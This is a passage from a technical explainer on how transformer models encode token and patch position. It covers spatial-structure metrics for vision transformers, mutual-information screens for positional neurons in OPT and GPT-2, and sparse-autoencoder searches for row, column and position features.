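A second control gives the floor, the value that the measurement takes when no position signal is left. The experimenter shuffles the patches and also sets the position table to zero, or sets every rotation angle to zero. Results from different depths or models are easier to compare on a scale where the floor is 0 and the intact model is 1:

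normalised SSDC = (observed − floor) / (intact − floor).

If the intact model scores 0.42 and the floor is 0.02, an altered model that scores 0.22 has kept half of its spatial structure.

A shuffled photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may not handle position in it exactly as it does in normal images.

### Ten pretrained models

Mannes is also the first author of *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, the preprint from October 2026 in which Mannes and colleagues apply these measurements to models that other groups had trained. As a preprint, it has not yet had the scrutiny of peer review. It covers these ten models:

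| Model | Position encoding | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Learned table | Labels, on a larger version of ImageNet and then the standard one |
| DINO | Learned table | ImageNet without labels |
| AugReg | Learned table | ImageNet labels, with a recipe built on data augmentation and regularisation |
| SAM | Learned table | ImageNet labels, with sharpness-aware minimisation |
| DeiT-III | Learned table | ImageNet labels |
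| naver, base and small | Rotary | ImageNet labels, with a recipe that follows DeiT-III |
| reg1-gap | Rotary | ImageNet labels |
| DINOv3 | Rotary | A large image collection without labels |
| Hybrid | Both | Same recipe as naver |

SAM here means the training method, not the Segment Anything model. All ten models are base-size except the naver model, which is small. Mannes and colleagues ran them on 224 by 224 images, which gives a 14 by 14 grid, and most measurements use 1,000 images. They call an attention layer plus its feed-forward network a block and number the twelve blocks from 0. They measure the hidden state as it enters a block, so a value at block 4 reflects the effect of blocks 0 to 3.

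The floors are close to zero, at most 0.021 for the models with only a learned table and 0.029 for those with only rotary encoding. Mannes and colleagues compute SSDC for each image and then average the results. Mannes's earlier work averaged the similarities before computing SSDC, so the absolute values are not directly comparable.

### Identifiable but not grid-like

One test by Mannes and colleagues completely separates probes from SSDC. They permuted the rows of the position tables in the supervised, DINO, AugReg and SAM models, so that each place on the grid received another place's vector. They used the same permutation throughout, then measured the hidden states at block 2.

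| Model | SSDC, intact | SSDC, permuted table | Exact-position probe, permuted table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.76 | 0.01 | 100.0% |
| DINO | 0.47 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| AugReg | 0.75 | 0.01 | 100.0% |
| SAM | 0.55 | 0.00 | 100.0% |

The probe succeeds because each place still has its own vector and the probe learns its weights after the permutation. It would succeed with a table of random numbers for the same reason. SSDC drops because neighbouring places no longer have similar vectors, as when we swapped B and D in the four-patch example. With thousands of pairs instead of six, a random arrangement almost always scores close to 0. When Mannes and colleagues set the table to zero instead of permuting it, both measures collapsed, and the probe's accuracy fell to about 0.5%.

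An exact-position probe therefore measures whether positions can be identified, while SSDC measures whether the model arranges them like a grid. A claim that a model "has a map of the image" needs evidence of that grid-like arrangement.

Conversely, hidden states can follow the grid closely even when a probe usually can't recover the exact patch from them. At block 4 of DINOv3, SSDC is 0.95, but the exact-position probe is right only 32% of the time. The row and column probes are right 75% and 77% of the time.

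### How position changes with depth

With shuffled patches, models with a learned position table show spatial structure before the first block runs. By block 2, SSDC reaches 93% of its peak in the supervised model and 54 to 90% in the other three table-only models for which Mannes and colleagues report this figure. In rotary models, SSDC starts at the floor because the first rotation takes place inside block 0, and it reaches 68 to 100% of its peak by block 4.

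A comparison of two models suggests that differences in training don't explain these profiles. DeiT-III and the base-size naver model share a training recipe, and both classify about 84.6% of the test images correctly. In DeiT-III, SSDC starts at 0.57 at block 0, climbs to 0.84 at blocks 5 and 6, and drops to 0.38 at block 11. In the naver model, it starts at 0.03 and rises to 0.46. Attention adds spatial structure in the first eight blocks of the naver model but only in the first three of the supervised model.

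Exact-position probes, again with shuffled patches, give a much less uniform picture of the models with learned tables:

| Model | Block 0 | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 44.7% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| DINO | 69.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 79.7% | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| AugReg | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% | 66.9% | 35.3% |
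| SAM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% |

By the last block, a probe can read the exact position of 91% of the patches in SAM but only 8% in the supervised model, which is still about sixteen times chance. Both models learned to classify images from labels and use a learned position table, so neither the encoding nor the type of task explains the gap. Something else in the training recipe must, but the preprint doesn't isolate it.

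Between blocks 2 and 6 of DINO, SSDC rises from 0.47 to 0.86 while probe accuracy falls from 97% to 80%. The layout becomes more orderly as the exact position gets harder to read. A plausible reason is that neighbours become more similar, which makes them easier to confuse.

Small differences between probe scores mean little. The probe's accuracy on the intact DINO model at block 2 is 96% in one run and 99.9% in another that used a different rule for when to stop training the probe. SSDC also has a weakness. On 320 by 320 images, it falls by about a third at the last block of the three models trained at 224 by 224, although their classification accuracy hardly changes.

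*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related change in DINOv2, which also has a learned table. A linear probe can recover position up to the intermediate layers, but by the second-to-last layer the positional information occupies only about two dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for a row and a column coordinate, but neighbouring positions lie so close together that small variations in content could easily make them hard to distinguish. That would explain why the rough layout can still be recovered in layers where the exact position cannot. When Fel and colleagues removed the positional component, the patches of an image still formed a smooth, connected set. Something besides position therefore contributes to spatial order in the late layers, which is another reason to shuffle the patches before attributing that order to position.

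### Spatial structure and damaged images

The small models that Mannes trained himself have similar depth profiles, with an early peak for learned tables and sinusoids and a gradual rise for rotary encoding. He also removed fine detail from images, using either very heavy JPEG compression or a moderate blur, and measured each model's fragility, which he defined as the share of its normal accuracy that it lost.

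| Position signal | Accuracy on normal images | Fragility, JPEG | Fragility, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 69.0% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 65.7% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Learned table | 64.1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| None | 56.8% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Learned table, patches shuffled in training | 56.0% | 0.63 | 0.24 |

After JPEG compression, the rotary models still classify about 48% of the images correctly, compared with about 20% for the models without a position signal. Compression destroys texture but preserves layout, so a model that represents the layout can still use it to classify the image. The models in the last row have a position table but are nearly as fragile under compression as those with no signal, so position vectors that don't correspond to fixed places give little protection.

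Mannes then took the models with an ordinary learned table and scaled down the table without retraining. At full strength, the first block raises SSDC under shuffling by 0.47, and fragility under compression is 0.43. At half strength, the rise is 0.05 and fragility is 0.60. At 40%, there is no rise and fragility is 0.63. Scaling the table down further hardly makes the models more fragile.

Fragility thus grows as spatial structure disappears, but the experiment doesn't establish that one causes the other. Shrinking or zeroing a table can also hurt accuracy by producing hidden states unlike those in training. The least fragile models are also the most accurate on normal images. Mannes describes the relationship as strong but not shown to be causal, and limits the claim to small models and these two kinds of damage.

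## Finding position-selective neurons in language models

A probe can show that hidden states contain position, but it doesn't identify which units respond to it. Feed-forward neurons are a natural place to look because each produces one number per token, and an investigator can check whether that number depends on the token's position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of text models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The peer-reviewed version (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) uses the same formula and threshold. OPT models use learned position tables, so the results describe an older design.

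OPT suits this work because its neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream. Otherwise it fires, adding a multiple of its fixed output vector. Voita and colleagues first noticed positional behaviour while counting "dead" neurons, those that never fire on a large and varied collection of text. They found that some neurons fired only at the first few positions, whatever the kind of text.

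### The mutual-information screen

To search systematically, they ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of program code. They recorded only whether each neuron fired at each position, not how strongly. Let fₜ be the share of texts in which a neuron fires at position t, let f be its firing rate over all positions, and let T be 2,048. The mutual information between firing and position is then

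I = (1/T) Σₜ [fₜ log(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f))],

where a term with fₜ = 0 or 1 in front of the logarithm follows the usual rule that 0 · log 0 = 0. The score is 0 if the neuron fires equally often at every position, and it grows as position becomes a better guide to whether the neuron fires. Voita and colleagues kept every neuron above 0.05. Neither their main text nor the derivation in their appendix gives the base of the logarithm. The figures below use natural logarithms; base 2 would make each of them 1.44 times larger.

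If a neuron fires on the same half of the positions in every text, its overall rate f is 0.5. Every position then contributes log(1/0.5) = 0.69, so the score is also 0.69, the highest possible for an on-off signal.

A neuron that fires 60% of the time in the first half of the text and 40% in the second also has an overall rate of 0.5. Each position in the first half contributes 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.02, and each in the second half contributes the same. The neuron scores 0.02 and fails, which seems right for such a weak preference.

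The third case is a neuron that fires at the first 10 positions of every text and nowhere else. Its overall rate is 10/2,048, or 0.0049. The ten positions contribute 5.32 each and the other 2,038 contribute 0.0049 each, which gives an average of 0.03. This neuron fails too, even though its firing depends only on position. A neuron of this kind has to fire at 18 or more positions to pass with natural logarithms, or 12 or more with base 2. The screen therefore probably misses many of the neurons that prompted the search.

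The measure can also miss other neurons that depend on position. If a neuron fires on 10% of the tokens in the first half of a text and never in the second half (after position 1,024), it scores 0.04 and fails. Neurons that combine position with content in this way are easy to miss. A neuron that fires at every position but more strongly towards the end scores exactly 0, because the record contains only whether it fired.

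### Four patterns

The score also doesn't depend on the order of the positions. A neuron that fires throughout the first half of the text gets 0.69, as does one that fires at about a thousand positions scattered at random. Voita and colleagues therefore plotted firing rate against position to sort the neurons that passed. The examples in the table are invented to show what each pattern could look like.

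| Type | Firing rate across the text | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Switches repeatedly between high and low | On for 100 positions, off for the next 100, and so on | 0.69 |
| Two-sided | Reaches both 0 and 1, without oscillating | Always on up to position 1,024, always off afterwards | 0.69 |
| One-sided | Reaches 0 or 1, but not both | On for half the tokens up to position 1,024, always off afterwards | 0.22 |
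| Other | Depends on position but never settles at 0 or 1 | 80% in the first half, 20% in the second | 0.19 |

Each type has a strong and a weak version. In the first three types, the firing rate reaches exactly 0 or 1 over the relevant range in the strong version and only comes close in the weak one. In the last type, the strong version's firing rate changes smoothly with position, so the rate at one position predicts the rate at the next, while the weak version's rate is noisy.

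A strong oscillatory neuron fires if and only if the token's position falls within one of a set of ranges. It fires at the same positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, so the pattern is hard to explain by how texts typically begin and end. Voita and colleagues add that the output vectors of strong positional neurons don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next words. This conflicts with a common account of feed-forward layers as memories, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the text and promotes words likely to follow it.

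A helical position table, like GPT-2's, could produce both oscillatory and two-sided neurons. A neuron that reads one coordinate of the circle would receive an input that rises and falls with position, and the ReLU would turn it into regular bursts. A neuron that reads the axis of the helix would receive a steadily rising input and fire only beyond some cut-off, which is the two-sided pattern. However, Luo and Love found no clear periodic structure in the position table of the smallest OPT model, which has many oscillatory neurons. Either a weak oscillation in the table is enough to produce them, or the first layers create a stronger one.

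### Scale, training length and depth

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, ten strong ones in the second layer together cover all positions. Combined with the two-sided neurons, which mark wider ranges, oscillatory neurons could give later layers a fairly exact position. Voita and colleagues infer this from the patterns and didn't try to decode position from the neurons.

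Larger models have two-sided and one-sided neurons but no oscillatory ones. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the two-sided neurons disappear too, and one-sided neurons become more common. The model with 350 million parameters is unusual in having positional neurons but no dead ones. It is also the only OPT model in which Luo and Love found a position table much like GPT-2's. It applies layer normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models apply it before. Nobody has shown that this placement causes either difference, but including this model in a comparison across sizes means that the placement of normalisation varies as well as size.

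To study the effect of training length, Voita and colleagues trained their own version of the 125-million-parameter model on an open copy of GPT-2's training data. This dataset has about 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT. The model had very strong positional neurons after 50,000 and 150,000 batches, but oscillatory ones appeared only in the model trained for 300,000. A version without position encoding also developed positional neurons, but none oscillated even after 300,000 batches.

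How common positional neurons are also varies with depth, rising and falling once in roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest, where the patterns are weaker. The most common type can change between the two stages, as it does from two-sided to oscillatory in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The first stage coincides with the layers that contain many dead neurons and many neurons that detect particular words or short phrases. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model uses position locally at first, to recognise such phrases, and later to handle longer contexts, but they didn't test this by ablating any positional neurons.

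### Do larger models abstract away from absolute position?

Voita and colleagues take the trend with size as a sign that stronger models tend to abstract away from absolute position and rely on something more meaningful. The screen supports a narrower claim, that neurons with sharp, repeating position ranges disappear as models grow. The screen's blind spots can't easily explain this, because a neuron that fires in half of all positions scores 0.69 in a model of any size.

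It is much less certain whether the remaining positional information also declines. A neuron's score can't exceed the value it would have if its firing depended on position alone, and that maximum is low for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires less than about 0.9% of the time can't score high enough to count as positional. In larger OPT models, more neurons are dead (over 70% in some layers of the largest one) and the others fire less often. Their early layers could therefore contain more neurons that respond to a narrow range of positions and still appear less positional. The later layers aren't sparse in this way, so this problem mainly affects the first half of the network.

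Many neurons could also each carry a little information about position. Suppose 100 neurons each fire 60% of the time in the first half of the text and 40% in the second, independently of one another given the position. Each scores 0.02, so the screen discards all of them. But guessing "first half" whenever more than 50 of them fire would be right about 98% of the time. A later layer could do the same with a weighted sum. Real neurons are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a larger model has far more of them to combine.

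*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier behavioural test of the idea on the same family of models. The experiment left each text unchanged but numbered its tokens from, say, 101 instead of 1. The distances between tokens stay the same, so the shift should hardly affect the performance of a model that had abstracted away from absolute position. On six language tasks, OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters mostly did worse with shifted positions, especially without worked examples in the prompt, and larger models were affected more.

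This counts against the idea, though not decisively. In training, a token at position 101 always has a hundred tokens before it, but here it has almost none. The larger models may be reacting to that mismatch rather than to the position itself. The effect is also erratic, since for many prompts the model is most accurate at some shifted position.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a position table may need more data or training as the number of parameters grows. Oscillatory neurons also appeared late in the small retrained model, so the trend with size may exist only because the largest OPT models hadn't trained long enough for their size to develop such neurons. I would treat this only as a possibility, because larger models usually learn faster from the same data. Training large and small models for different lengths would test it.

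Newer models also provide evidence against a simple decline with size. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) that rotary models respond to absolute position even though their encoding supplies only offsets. They measured how much adding two tokens' absolute positions improves a prediction of the attention between them that already uses the offset. In Llama 3 models, the improvement is 0.012 at 1 billion parameters and 0.014 at both 3 billion and 8 billion. The part they attribute to the hidden states, rather than to the causal mask, more than doubles from the smallest model to the middle one and then levels off.

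Ruscio and colleagues also removed the single direction in the smallest model's hidden states that best predicts position, and their measure fell by only 3%. They attribute just 18% of the total to that model's hidden states, so removing all positional information from them might not have lowered the measure by much more than 18%. Even so, one direction accounts for only a small part of the effect, as one would expect if position is spread widely. The result doesn't refute the trend in OPT, because the models and the measure are different, but it does show that a lack of conspicuous positional units is poor evidence that a model makes little use of position.

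### Later searches

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked whether models that differ only in their random starting weights develop the same neurons. They compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated with it most strongly, and averaged those correlations. They called the neuron universal if this average was more than 0.5 higher than the average it reached with random mixtures of neurons. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this standard.

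Some of the universal neurons are positional. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the mutual-information screen and found a variety of patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. This extends the OPT result to another model family and to a different activation function, GELU, whose output is almost never exactly zero. Since separately trained copies develop matching neurons, these neurons are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

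Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons somewhat unexpected, because the position table could supply the same vectors directly and with less noise. One possible explanation is that the table has to work for every head and neuron at once. GPT-2's table lies mostly along a smooth curve, and a neuron can turn a smooth input into a sharp boundary, which a weighted sum of the table's coordinates can't do. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

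Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting the universal neurons to zero made the models' predictions worse, and zeroing those in the first layer did the most damage. Gurnee and colleagues found positional neurons in that layer, among others, but it also contains many neurons that respond to particular words. Nandan and colleagues didn't ablate the two groups separately, so the damage can't be attributed to the positional neurons. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, around 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little, which is surprising enough to need replication.

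As of October 2026, there appears to be no published screen of this kind for rotary models. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia, a family of rotary text models, in their search for universal neurons, but their examples of positional neurons come from GPT-2. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* gives one reason neuron studies have favoured older designs.

The 2025 paper points out that a rotary head may attend more to one token than to another at some distances and less at others, so a description of what the head passes to a neuron may have to include position. A preliminary look at Pythia didn't rule this out.

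The screen itself avoids this obstacle because it needs only a record of when neurons fire. The hidden states of rotary models also contain position information that such neurons could respond to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 32 sequences of 128 tokens, each a start marker followed by random tokens. Averaging the hidden states at each position, halfway through the network, gave a usable substitute for the missing position table. It is not known whether individual neurons in these models mark position ranges, as they do in the smaller OPT models.

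## Finding position-selective features with sparse autoencoders

Screening neurons one at a time works best if individual neurons hold the position signal, but they may not. A network doesn't have to represent each property with its own neuron. If it represents more properties than it has dimensions, some of their directions must also overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated properties, and each of those properties is spread over many neurons, like the hundred weak position neurons in the earlier example. The residual stream, where a learned table adds its position vectors, has coordinates rather than neurons.

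Investigators can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for the directions themselves. An SAE is a small network, trained separately on a model's hidden states, that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and investigators can screen them for position just as they screen neurons.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

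The two searches for positional features in vision transformers described next use the TopK design, which has two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the hidden state and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so at most k features fire on any token. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by its activation in z.

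The reconstruction error is what the SAE fails to reproduce, ε = x − x̂. Training makes its squared length as small as possible. Dividing by the squared length of the (normalised) hidden state gives the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = |x − x̂|² / |x|².

An SAE can have a low FVU and still fail to capture position. In a toy example, the hidden state is (3, 1), where the first coordinate stands for fur and the second for the top row. The dictionary has one feature for each, with k = 1 and no offset. The fur feature scores 3 and the top-row feature scores 1, so only the fur feature fires. The reconstruction is (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). The FVU is only 1/10, but the error contains all of the positional information.

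### A survey of three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a search through all the layers of three base-size ViTs: a supervised model, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each layer, the researchers tried several dictionary sizes and values of k and chose an SAE with an FVU below 0.15. They then drew 640 examples per layer from the SAE features and the raw neurons and rated how interpretable each one was, without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. This supports using features in general, but the ratings were not specifically about position.

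The researchers also labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, using eleven categories such as colour, texture and object. They labelled a feature "positional" if it consistently picked out a fixed place in the image, whatever the image showed. To find position detectors automatically, they reused the mutual-information screen that Voita and colleagues had applied to neurons, with image patches in place of text positions and the same threshold of 0.05. They report that other reasonable thresholds give similar results, because the position detectors' scores are clearly separated from those of other features.

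On a 14 by 14 grid, a feature that always fires in one row and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms and easily passes the screen. A feature that always fires on one patch and nowhere else scores only 0.03, or 0.046 with base-2 logarithms, and fails in both cases. On text, the screen likewise misses neurons that mark only the first few tokens.

In the early layers, the detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches. Those that single out a patch must also fire at least occasionally on others, or they could not have passed. Together, the detectors cover the whole grid. In deeper layers their patterns become diffuse, which the researchers attribute to attention mixing positional information from different patches. Competition within the SAE could add to the blurring, because as content takes up more of the hidden state, a weak positional feature will less often be among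 the k highest scores.

The same work traces how position detectors feed other features. To estimate how much an upstream feature u contributes to a target feature m through an intermediate feature d, it multiplies two gradients by u's distance from its median activation u′:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′).

If u is 2 above its median, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 1 for each unit of d, then u's contribution to m through d is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. Working backwards from the target and keeping only the largest contributions at each layer gives a circuit, a small diagram of which features affect which.

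One such circuit leads to a feature in layer 3 (counting from 0) that fires on the left side of objects. It includes a broad position detector in layer 1, which takes input from two sharper ones in layer 0. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* concludes that position detectors supply other features with spatial information that helps the model determine how objects are arranged.

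This is suggestive, but the evidence is a gradient estimate for a single feature. The researchers tested their method by removing circuits for image classes, but did not test this circuit this way. The method averages each feature over all the patches, so the circuit cannot show which patches influence which others. The reconstruction error of layer 2 also contributes, so some of the relevant information lies outside the dictionary. Photographers also tend to centre their subject, so a feature could use the left part of the image as a good clue to the object's left side without representing the object's layout.

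### A screen for row and column features

In an October 2026 preprint, Mannes and colleagues looked for positional features more narrowly. They trained one SAE for each of four models with a learned table (the supervised model, DINO, AugReg and SAM), on the hidden states entering block 2. Each SAE has 3,840 features, five times the width of the hidden state, and k is 64. They trained on all the tokens of 20,000 ImageNet images, and the FVU on held-out images is between 0.11 and 0.14.

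For each feature, they average the activation at every patch over many images, which gives a 14 by 14 map. If a(r, c) is the average activation at row r and column c, the row selectivity is

S_row = max over r of [mean over c of a(r, c)] / [mean over all r and c of a(r, c)],

the average in the most active row divided by the average over the whole grid. Column selectivity works the same way.

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 1 everywhere in one row and 0 elsewhere. Its most active row averages 1 and the grid averages 1/14, so its row selectivity is 14, the maximum. A feature spread evenly over two rows has a row selectivity of 7, and one that is equally active everywhere has a row selectivity of 1. The one-row feature's column selectivity is also 1, because every column has the same average activation.

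For each of the 196 positions, the screen shortlists the features that are more active there than elsewhere, then keeps the one with the highest row selectivity and the one with the highest column selectivity. This could yield up to 392 features, but neighbouring positions mostly share the same ones, so only 18 to 24 remain in each model.

| Model | Features kept | Mean row selectivity | Mean column selectivity |
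|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| DINO | 18 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| AugReg | 20 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| SAM | 24 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

The selectivity values matter more than the number of features, because the screen picks a feature at every position even if none there is very selective. Mannes and colleagues treat values above about 6 as concentrated. Three of the models average above that, and DINO averages slightly below it. In the supervised model, nine of the ten row features and nine of the ten column features are each picked in a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, which is consistent with average selectivity values between 7 and 8. The remaining row feature and column feature are picked only at scattered patches.

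To check that the features respond to position rather than content, Mannes and colleagues plotted some of them on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, then shuffled the patches. The positional features activated in the same bands in all three photographs, and shuffling did not move the bands. Two of the plotted features were less selective. The SAM row feature also activated in a separate band lower down, at row 12, and the DINO column feature responded only faintly and over a wide area.

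For each model, these plots show the one row feature and one column feature that the screen assigned to a single patch, so they illustrate the check for eight of the 82 features. Ablation provides much stronger evidence, because removing the whole set of features also removes most of the grid-like structure in the hidden states.

### Position features in text models

The easiest place to look for position features in a text model is the input to GPT-2's first layer, where each hidden state is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) examined an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on these states from texts of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so they could compute the SAE's response to every token at every position, roughly 6.4 million combinations, without choosing sample texts.

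They expected each feature to depend on the token or on the position, but not on both. To find the positional ones, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of these averages:

pᵢ = max over positions of [mean over tokens of fᵢ(token, position)].

Only about 50 features have a high score. Their activation hardly changes with the token, and the two kinds of feature are almost entirely separate. Each positional feature fires over one continuous range of positions. The first few positions each have their own feature, sometimes several, while later positions share features.

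Chughtai and Lau attribute the sharing of features between positions to the position table, whose adjacent rows are very similar except near the start, and to the training penalty on the number of active features, which discourages near-duplicates. They predict that a larger dictionary would divide the positions more finely.

Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, each positional feature's response is close to a sine wave that rises above zero only once within 128 tokens. One would expect this from GPT-2's helical table, which returns to the same side after a full turn.

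The wave causes errors in the SAE beyond position 128. Features for early positions start firing again, so the SAE represents late tokens as if they came much earlier. Content features also fire incorrectly. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in the text. The SAE was not trained on the later position vectors and has no features for them, so it maps them to nearby directions. The reconstruction error becomes larger than that of a random vector of similar length.

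The study took a few days and examined one SAE at one point in one model. Chughtai and Lau do not expect the clean separation to hold in later layers, where attention has mixed position with content. They also note that SAEs trained on Pythia, which uses rotary position embeddings, don't seem to break down on longer texts in this way.

Position also affects SAE activations in GPT-2 small's later layers. In most layers, the average activation over all features rises and falls about twice over 1,024 tokens, as if following two turns of the helix, but in layers 1 to 3 it does so four times. Zeroing or shuffling the position table removes the pattern, so the table must be its source. But an average over all features doesn't show which ones respond to position, or whether any do so independently of content. One speculative proposal is that a separate group of positional features exists in the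 first few layers and soon disappears.

Discarding SAE features that fire on a large share of tokens is a common clean-up step, but it could remove position-selective features. Researchers have often suspected that these dense features are artefacts of training, because SAEs are meant to find rare, specific features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many dense features in language models have recognisable functions, and that one class tracks position. When they trained a new SAE on hidden states with the dense features' directions removed, it learned far fewer dense features, which suggests that such features come from the model rather than from SAE training.

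With images, too, discarding frequent features before screening for position may remove the positional ones. Mannes and colleagues' positional features fire on 14 to 31% of tokens, while the typical feature in the same dictionaries fires on less than 0.5%. Even a feature that fired on exactly one row of patches would fire on 7% of all patches.

### Errors in identifying positional features

Each of these screens can pass features that aren't positional or miss some that are. The table below applies them to five invented features on a 14 by 14 grid, which all have an activation of 1 when they fire. The position score is Chughtai and Lau's measure, averaged over images instead of tokens. The last column adds the share of the variation in a feature's activation that position explains.

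| Where the feature fires | Mutual information | Row selectivity | Position score | Variation explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row, in every image | 0.26 | 14 | 1 | 100% |
| One patch, in every image | 0.03 | 14 | 1 | 100% |
| Every patch, in every image | 0 | 1 | 1 | No variation |
| One row, in half the images | 0.10 | 14 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Top three rows, in half the images | 0.19 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 44% |

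The position score doesn't distinguish a feature that marks one row from a feature that fires everywhere, so it needs to be read alongside a plot of activation against position. Row selectivity alone doesn't distinguish a feature for a whole row from one for a single patch, but comparing it with column selectivity does, because the single-patch feature also has a column selectivity of 14.

Features that depend partly or wholly on content are a more serious problem. The feature in the last row could be a sky detector in a collection where half the photographs have sky across the top. It doesn't respond to position itself, but its mutual information is almost four times the threshold, and its row selectivity of 4.7 is not far below the average for DINO's selected features. Shuffling the patches reveals this, because the sky patches then land anywhere on the grid and the selectivity falls to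 about 1. The criterion in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* doesn't include a shuffling test, so some of its position detectors could depend on content, particularly in deeper layers, where features respond more to objects and scenes.

Shuffling does not reveal a feature that combines position with content. A feature for sky in the top row would still fire only in that row after shuffling, whenever a sky patch landed there. The share of variation explained by position is more informative. If it is near 0% or 100% for every feature in a dictionary, the SAE has separated position from content, while values in between suggest a mixture. The features in the last two rows of the table, at 48% and 44%, would need further examination.

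A feature's strongest activation can also be caused by patches other than the one where it occurs. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a large CLIP model and traced each feature's activation back to the input patches responsible for it. In one image, a feature they call "despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but attention has carried the information there from patches that show spilled pills.

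To test their tracing method, Han and colleagues added patches to a blank image in order of importance. A feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by traced influence than when they ranked them by activation. They then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active in a different place from their cause were rare before layer 9, and all the early cases involved the class token. At layer 22, such features made up about 14%.

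A feature in a late layer that always peaks in the same corner doesn't necessarily represent that corner, because the model might be collecting information about the whole image there. This risk is much smaller at block 2, where Mannes and colleagues ran their screen, though Han and colleagues studied a different model and judged the mismatches by eye.

If Chughtai and Lau are right that larger dictionaries divide positions more finely, the 18 to 24 features in each ViT depend on the choice of 3,840 entries as well as on the model. Larger dictionaries are also less repeatable. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small from different random starting weights share about 83% of their features when each has 3,072 entries, but only about 55% when each has 12,288. A specific feature can also take over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a top-row feature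 may not activate on patches of sky because the dictionary has a separate feature for sky at the top. The resulting gap in the top-row feature's map comes from the SAE and doesn't mean that the model fails to represent the position of those patches.

For such reasons, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues treat SAE features only as candidates in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026). They followed features through a ViT's training and found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can shift, mostly early in training and more often to earlier layers than later ones. They looked only at the class token, which has no place on the grid, so it is unknown whether positional features shift in the same way.

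The choice of layer matters even in a fully trained model. Mannes and colleagues chose block 2 because the supervised model's spatial structure is nearly at its peak there, and ten blocks remain in which to observe the effects of an ablation. A screen near the output of the same model would probably find much less, since even a trained probe seldom recovers the exact position there. In a rotary ViT, a screen may find little at any layer. At five depths of the base-size naver model, no feature had a selectivity above 3.4, and the SAE distorted the spatial structure it was meant to reveal.

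## Checking whether the features cover every position

Once a screen has found a set of position-selective units, the next step is to work out how much of the model's position signal the set accounts for. Papers often report that such a set covers all positions, but readers can take this to mean three different things:

- Coverage: every position activates at least one unit in the set.
- Resolution: different positions give different patterns of activity across the set.
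- Completeness: the set holds all the position information in the hidden state, so none remains after someone removes the units.

A text of four tokens can show how coverage and resolution differ. The table describes three sets of units, where each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

| Units in the set | Patterns at positions 1 to 4 | Coverage | Positions it can tell apart |
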